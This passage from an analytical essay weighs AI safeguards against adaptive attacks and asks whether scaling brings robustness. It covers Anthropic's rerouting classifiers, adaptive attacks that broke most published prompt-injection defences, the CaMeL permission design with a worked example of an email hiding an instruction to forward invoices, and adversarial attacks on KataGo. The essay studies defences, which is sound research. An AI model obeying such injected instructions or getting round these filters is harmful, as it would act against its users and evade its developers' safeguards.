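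With rerouting, a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of none, so the developer can use a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests it considers probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter should then get answers only to requests in this harmless margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

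In June, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The filters were broadest in biology, where Fable 5 initially answered almost no questions itself. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the filters also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating the model, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

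In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but it published no comparison of how well the old and new versions resist jailbreaks. The change may have made the classifier easier to jailbreak, or the better rules may have reduced false alarms without weakening it.

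Rerouting limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do, but it also exposes that model's weaknesses, as happened with Opus 4.8 in the tests of coding agents. The weaker model therefore needs its own safeguards, and Anthropic now also blocks or reroutes a narrow set of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 5.5.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Anthropic's results look surprisingly good beside those of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 published defences they tested. Against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder of the user's task, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time,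 and past the fourth 71% of the time.

Another defence relied on a hidden check. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the check, and 95% of the time when they did. Against a selection of the defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 people in a public competition, between them, succeeded in every case.

Several differences may explain why Anthropic's filters held up better. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers trained on known attacks. The researchers' search program also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an attacker can use to check whether a change has helped. Users of a commercial service don't normally get that score.

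The filters also had to detect different things. Instructions for making a nerve agent have recognisable content, however the attacker asks for them. A prompt injection may look like an ordinary office notice about filing or permissions, so a filter that blocked all such notices would block the real ones too. Finally, a prompt injection has to work only once, whereas Anthropic counted a serious failure only when a single attack worked on most of the questions.

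Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, although filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* that lightweight defences tested on small open models stopped simple attacks but consistently failed against long prompts with elaborate reasoning.

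### Whether a filter needs to be large

A classifier that guards a model can also be attacked, so the question of whether scale brings robustness applies to it too, though it is smaller and has a narrower job.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardNet* that a filter's size matters less than the variety of attacks in its training data and a well-chosen threshold. Their filter, GuardNet, combines three small networks with about 47 million parameters in total. The researchers measure performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a filter catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. Adding more varied training data to an early version raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.87, with no change in the network's design. When they later removed some datasets for licensing reasons, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.02.

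This is decent evidence that coverage matters, but it doesn't show that coverage matters more than size. GuardNet's headline F1 of 0.92 was measured on 50 invented prompts, some of which may resemble its training data, using a threshold chosen to suit those prompts. With the default threshold, its F1 was 0.77. On 200 prompts new to the system, GuardNet scored 0.71, while general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.83 and 0.81.

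Even GuardNet's score of 0.71 is only slightly better than the 0.67 a filter would get by flagging all 200 prompts, half of which were harmful. GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts at this setting but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

GuardNet beat several filters about four times its size, and one 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.43, so size alone doesn't determine performance. But these models differ in much more than size. Neves and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that developed GuardNet, didn't test it against adaptive attacks.

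Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, then trained classifiers of one size on different amounts of data. At least when the attacks were fixed, larger classifiers caught more of them at the same rate of false alarms, and so did classifiers trained with more data or more ways of varying the examples.

A filter still has some advantages over making the main model more robust. The attacker has to get past both the filter and the model with the same prompt, and the developer can update the filter without retraining the model. The filter also needs to recognise only a few subjects.

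### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Limiting what an agent may do can stop attacks that a filter fails to recognise. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a design of this kind, called CaMeL, in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it works and proposes several extensions.

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but doesn't read untrusted material. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and documents, and can only return data in a preset format. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and who may access it. Before the agent uses a tool, such as one that sends email, ordinary code checks these labels against written policies.

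Suppose a user tells an email assistant: "Send Priya the agenda for Thursday, then tell me if her last email objects to the date." The privileged model plans the following steps:

1. Look up Priya's address in the user's contacts.
2. Send the agenda to that address.
3. Fetch Priya's last email.
4. Have the quarantined model answer yes or no: does she object to the date?
5. Show the answer to the user.

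An attacker has broken into Priya's account and hidden in the email an instruction to forward all the user's invoices to an outside address. An ordinary assistant, which uses one model both to read the email and to control the tools, might obey. In CaMeL, the quarantined model that reads the email may be completely fooled, but it can't send email and can return only "yes" or "no". The attacker can make that answer wrong but can't add a step to the plan.

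Now suppose the user says, "Send the agenda to the address Priya gives in her email." The plan requires the assistant to use data from the email, so an attacker could supply the wrong address. CaMeL has labelled the address as untrusted, and its default policy blocks any tool call that depends on untrusted data. The agenda is therefore not sent, even if Priya wrote the email herself and gave her new work address.

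Blocking honest requests like this one makes the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated jobs for AI agents, and attribute many of the failures to its treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They don't report the same agent's completion rate without CaMeL, but CaMeL can lower that rate by at most 33 percentage points, and probably lowers it by less, since an unprotected agent fails at some tasks too.

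CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of calls to language models, and an organisation with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each. Tallam and Miller suggest relaxing the default checks for less risky actions. The agent could read public or open data after a basic check and ask for confirmation before changing the user's own files. Sending email or money would still need full checks and stronger approval. This would probably let the agent finish more tasks, but they don't test this on CaMeL. They also warn that people who see too many confirmation requests get tired and start approving them without reading.

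### What permission limits leave open

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested didn't include a design like CaMeL, so their results neither support nor undermine it. The argument for it rests on its structure. In the first email task, an attacker with a thousand times as much compute can write a more persuasive injection but can still produce only a yes or a no. By contrast, an attacker who uses more compute against a classifier gets more chances to find an input that the classifier misjudges.

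CaMeL's guarantee depends on the quality of its policies and the code that enforces them. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that secret data can influence public outputs only through approved channels, and Tallam and Miller recommend adding one. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. CaMeL doesn't check what the agent tells its user, so a summary of a malicious document could pass the attacker's request on to the user, who might carry it out.

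Permission limits also don't stop most jailbreaks. CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the harm is often in the text of the answer. An answer about weapons uses no tool that a policy could block, so the developer still needs a classifier or a model that refuses.

Some legitimate tasks don't fit these limits. If a user says "Read my manager's email and do whatever it asks", the task is to follow instructions in untrusted text. The privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email, and a policy that allowed any steps the email specified would also allow steps an attacker put there. A more capable model might plan better and so finish more tasks within the limits, but it couldn't finish this one without the user's approval for each risky step.

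## Whether this counts against the scaling hypothesis

Adversarial failures count against some versions of the scaling hypothesis and leave others untouched. People who write about it often call their versions "weak" and "strong", but they use the words in different ways. For robustness, it helps to separate three claims:

- Weak: with more compute, data and parameters, known methods keep improving at whatever developers train them to do.
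- Middle: known methods will also produce robustness, once developers spend enough compute on adversarial training.
- Strong: general scaling produces robustness by itself, with no training against attacks.

### Branwen and Sutton

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen defends a strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can keep training larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour "will emerge naturally". Branwen includes robustness among the promised benefits but mentions adversarial robustness only in a footnote. Large image classifiers keep getting better at new tasks after their scores on the original task level off, and Branwen wonders there whether they are gaining adversarial robustness.

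The essay also says that AlphaZero reached superhuman Go without "delusions", positions that a program persistently misjudges. That example hasn't held up, because an attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero and similar programs misjudge rings of stones.

Branwen's main argument is that larger models should eventually fix even rare mistakes, because these are what remain once a model has learned everything easier. A language model that always gets the gender of a pronoun right, instead of guessing, improves its average score by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any person would notice the error. KataGo shows how little a model can gain in training from fixing such a mistake. If vulnerable rings turn up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, as Wu estimates, a network that judged them all perfectly would win at most one extra game in a thousand. Yet the same mistake makes KataGo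 lose 97% of its games against an attacker who builds a ring every time. An image classifier may gain even less from learning to resist attacks on pixels, since ordinary photographs almost never contain the attacker's changes, and the fragile features behind many of these attacks help the classifier on its training data.

In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen lists adversarial examples among the anomalies that the scaling picture doesn't explain. Branwen writes that they seem to weaken as parameters increase, but "not necessarily with regular compute-optimal scaling", in which developers increase parameters and data together. Drawing on Bubeck and Sellke, Branwen suggests that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as it had. Nobody has enough text to train such a model in the usual way, so Branwen proposes training it on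 a small, varied dataset with alternating large and small adjustments, to knock it out of solutions that rely on memorised data. Branwen calls the idea speculative but predicts that such a model would be immune to adversarial attacks. Branwen therefore still expects larger models to solve the problem, but no longer if developers scale them as they do now.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He counts computer vision as a success based on its ordinary performance and doesn't mention adversarial examples. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Adversarial training uses both, since it searches for an attack and then learns from it, so the essay fits the middle version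 better than the strong one.

Sutton's history also suggests that Wu's hand-made ring positions would help for a while and then stop, and that automated rounds of attack and defence would go further. The Go experiments don't settle this, because new adversaries beat both defences. Security also differs from the computer chess in Sutton's history, because cheaper computation helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas it made chess programs faster but did nothing for Kasparov.

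### What would refute each version

The weak version would fail if models stopped improving at their training task as compute grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, define their weak version more narrowly, as the claim that error on new test data falls as a power law of training compute. They consider this claim easy to refute, since the curve would only have to flatten, but uninteresting by itself, because people care about what models can do. Adversarial examples don't count against the weak version. KataGo kept getting stronger at ordinary Go while it had the ring weakness, and on CIFAR-10 even the loss under attack falls smoothly with compute, though slowly and perhaps towards a plateau.

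The strong version is easiest to test in a form that Gleave had heard from many believers in scaling. Posting on Reddit as ARGleave, he described their view that a network reaching human level on average will also get human-level robustness "for free", because it will have learned the right representation. A system that outplays people on average but loses to a strategy that an amateur can beat refutes this idea, at least as a general rule. Gleave wrote that the Go attack was partly meant to show that the idea was false.

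At that stage the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little, and another commenter suggested that the network failed only because it had trained with more search. Gleave guessed that search would make the problem less severe without eliminating it, but called this an open question. The later cyclic attack supported his guess, since it works even against very deep search.

A more modest form of the strong version claims only that robustness rises with general scale. Refuting it would require models that differ only in size, an attack run afresh on each, and a success rate that doesn't fall as the models grow. Howe's classifiers come close, since size helped on some tasks but not on others. That is good evidence that size doesn't dependably improve robustness up to about 12 billion parameters. Larger models might behave differently, but the frontier models that people can attack have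 all had safety training, so outsiders can't use them to test the effect of general scale alone.

The middle version of the hypothesis would fail if further adversarial training stopped making new attacks harder to find. No reported result comes close to showing this. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more compute for each gain in win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo computationally infeasible to exploit, though nine rounds did not achieve this. For language-model classifiers, the compute needed for an attack also rose with defence compute, but by a smaller proportion. The evidence is much worse for the expectation that adversarial training will reach human-level robustness with a practical amount of compute, since reaching it on thumbnail images would take an estimated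 $10^{30}$ FLOPs.

### Objections to the evidence

One objection is that KataGo is too small to test the scaling hypothesis. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of 256 channels, or roughly 50 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. If robustness needs size, a small network's failure is weak evidence about large ones. But KataGo was trained with far more compute than its size suggests. Tseng and colleagues put it at 21,681 V100-days, which would be about three-quarters of GPT-3's training compute if the chips ran at full speed. Chips rarely do, so the real share is smaller. A better reply is that we don't need to extrapolate from KataGo, because attackers still break frontier language models thousands of times its size.

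Another objection is that ordinary training doesn't optimize for good worst-case performance, so it's no surprise that models lack it. This is true, and it defends the middle version of the hypothesis well, but it doesn't help the strong version, which holds that developers don't need to train for it specifically.

Go also weakens the excuse. As *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, points out, a Go program's main task is to withstand an opponent. KataGo's training did reward robustness, though only against copies of itself.

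The narrowness of Go programs is a reason to doubt that their vulnerability counts against the scaling hypothesis. A program trained only on Go has no other knowledge to apply to a strange position, but a more general system might. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend trying the attack on other games.

Robustness improves with size or data in some cases, and critics of the strong version accept this. The FAR.AI essay notes that image classifiers become more robust when developers first train them on a larger dataset. More capable language models were also harder to jailbreak in Panfilov's tests, but those models had had safety training. Under Panfilov's formula, their advantage disappears if attackers improve at the same rate. A defender of the strong version therefore has to specify whether robustness should rise against today's attackers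 or against attackers who also use the newest models.

### Whether people are any better

People make mistakes too, so perhaps nobody should expect machines to be perfectly robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are hard to find because experiments on people are expensive and researchers can't inspect a brain as they can a network. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen considers people "largely immune". On that view, pictures designed to fool people work to some degree, but they cause serious errors only when the distortions are so large that the errors no longer mean much.

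We can't tell from the measurements which of these views is right. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people saw photographs that AutoAttack had altered to fool a network. For the people, this was a fixed attack, and withstanding a fixed attack would be weak evidence that a machine is robust. An adaptive attack on a person would require a copy of that person who never tires, learns or remembers. KataGo's attackers had roughly the equivalent, because they were attacking a frozen network.

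If people are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, machines have a lower standard to meet, but the best CIFAR-10 network still falls well short of people on the valid pictures. Human vulnerability would also count against the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, because if people have the general ability that scaling aims for and an opponent can still exploit them, general ability doesn't guarantee robustness.

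### How either side could avoid ever being wrong

The strong version of the scaling hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss holds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as a model's error falls. They argue that nobody can refute it, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. The claim that robustness will arrive "with enough scale" is a different one, but it has the same defect, because its defenders can respond to any failure by saying that the model was too small.

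The FAR.AI essay considers an argument of this kind, that current systems offer only an imitation of intelligence and that many of their weaknesses will disappear once systems are truly intelligent. The essay calls this plausible but deeply uncertain. The argument becomes empty if the only sign of true intelligence is that attacks no longer work.

Claims with numbers are much easier to test. Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimate for ImageNet, for example, has an upper end of 100 billion parameters. If an adversarially trained classifier of that size were no more robust than one with 1 billion, that would count heavily against the idea that classifiers lack robustness because they are too small. Branwen's figure of 100 trillion is also definite, but far more expensive to test.

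Successes can cause the same problem. Anthropic's filters are language models trained on large amounts of generated text, so an enthusiast could credit scaling for them, while a sceptic could credit the written rules and the design. Branwen's proposed model would be enormous and need an unusual training schedule, so if it worked, both sides would claim it. A reasonable rule is to credit scaling only with what an unchanged method gains from more compute, and to credit a new method with any improvement it makes at the same compute. By this rule, scaling probably deserves most of the credit for the recent ImageNet record, which came largely from using known adversarial training on far more data. It deserves almost none for permission limits like CaMeL's, since ordinary code enforces them.

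Sceptics can also explain away contrary evidence. The FAR.AI essay divides defences into broken ones and "those that have not yet attracted concerted effort to break them". The record supports this, but anyone who treats it as a law can dismiss every defence that survives. The essay still gives a 65% chance that researchers eventually solve adversarial robustness (20% before AI transforms the world and 45% afterwards) and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

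*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), an early version of Howe's study, reported that larger models without adversarial training "tend to be more resistant to attack", though the effect was weak and noisy. The 2025 version, which covers more tasks and models, concludes that they are "not consistently more robust". Both descriptions can be accurate, and an advocate of the scaling hypothesis could quote the first while a critic quotes the second.

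### A fair test

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions, experiments and analyses in advance, as Canale did. A test of the strong and middle versions could work like this:

1. Train one family of models across a thousandfold range of training compute, with several runs at each size where that is affordable. Give half of them general training only. Spend an extra 1% of compute on adversarial training for the other half.
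2. Choose a task with clear right answers that every model does well without an attack, and write down what the attacker may change, see and spend.
3. Register the attack methods before training starts, keep at least one secret from the defenders, and run each method afresh against every finished model.
4. Use two attack budgets. The first is the same for every model. The second is a fixed share of each model's training compute, to represent attackers who keep pace.
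5. Publish the success rate per attempt as well as the rate over many attempts.

The choice of measure can make a gradual change look sudden, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also point out about other abilities. Suppose that the success rate per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5% and then to 0.05%, and that attempts are independent. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 attempts is then nearly 100%, 63% and 10%, respectively. By this measure, the second tenfold improvement looks like a breakthrough after a modest first one.

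Each side would also have to commit to a number. Advocates of the strong version might predict that the odds of a successful attack halve with every tenfold increase in training compute, even without adversarial training and against the growing budget. An attack that worked half the time on the smallest model would then work 11% of the time on the largest. If the rate stayed near 50%, their prediction would have failed. Advocates of the middle version could make the same prediction about the adversarially trained models. Anyone who expects the improvement to begin only beyond the largest model tested would have to name the size at which it starts. Gleave also asks whether robustness will improve fast enough, and a prediction about that would need a date as well.
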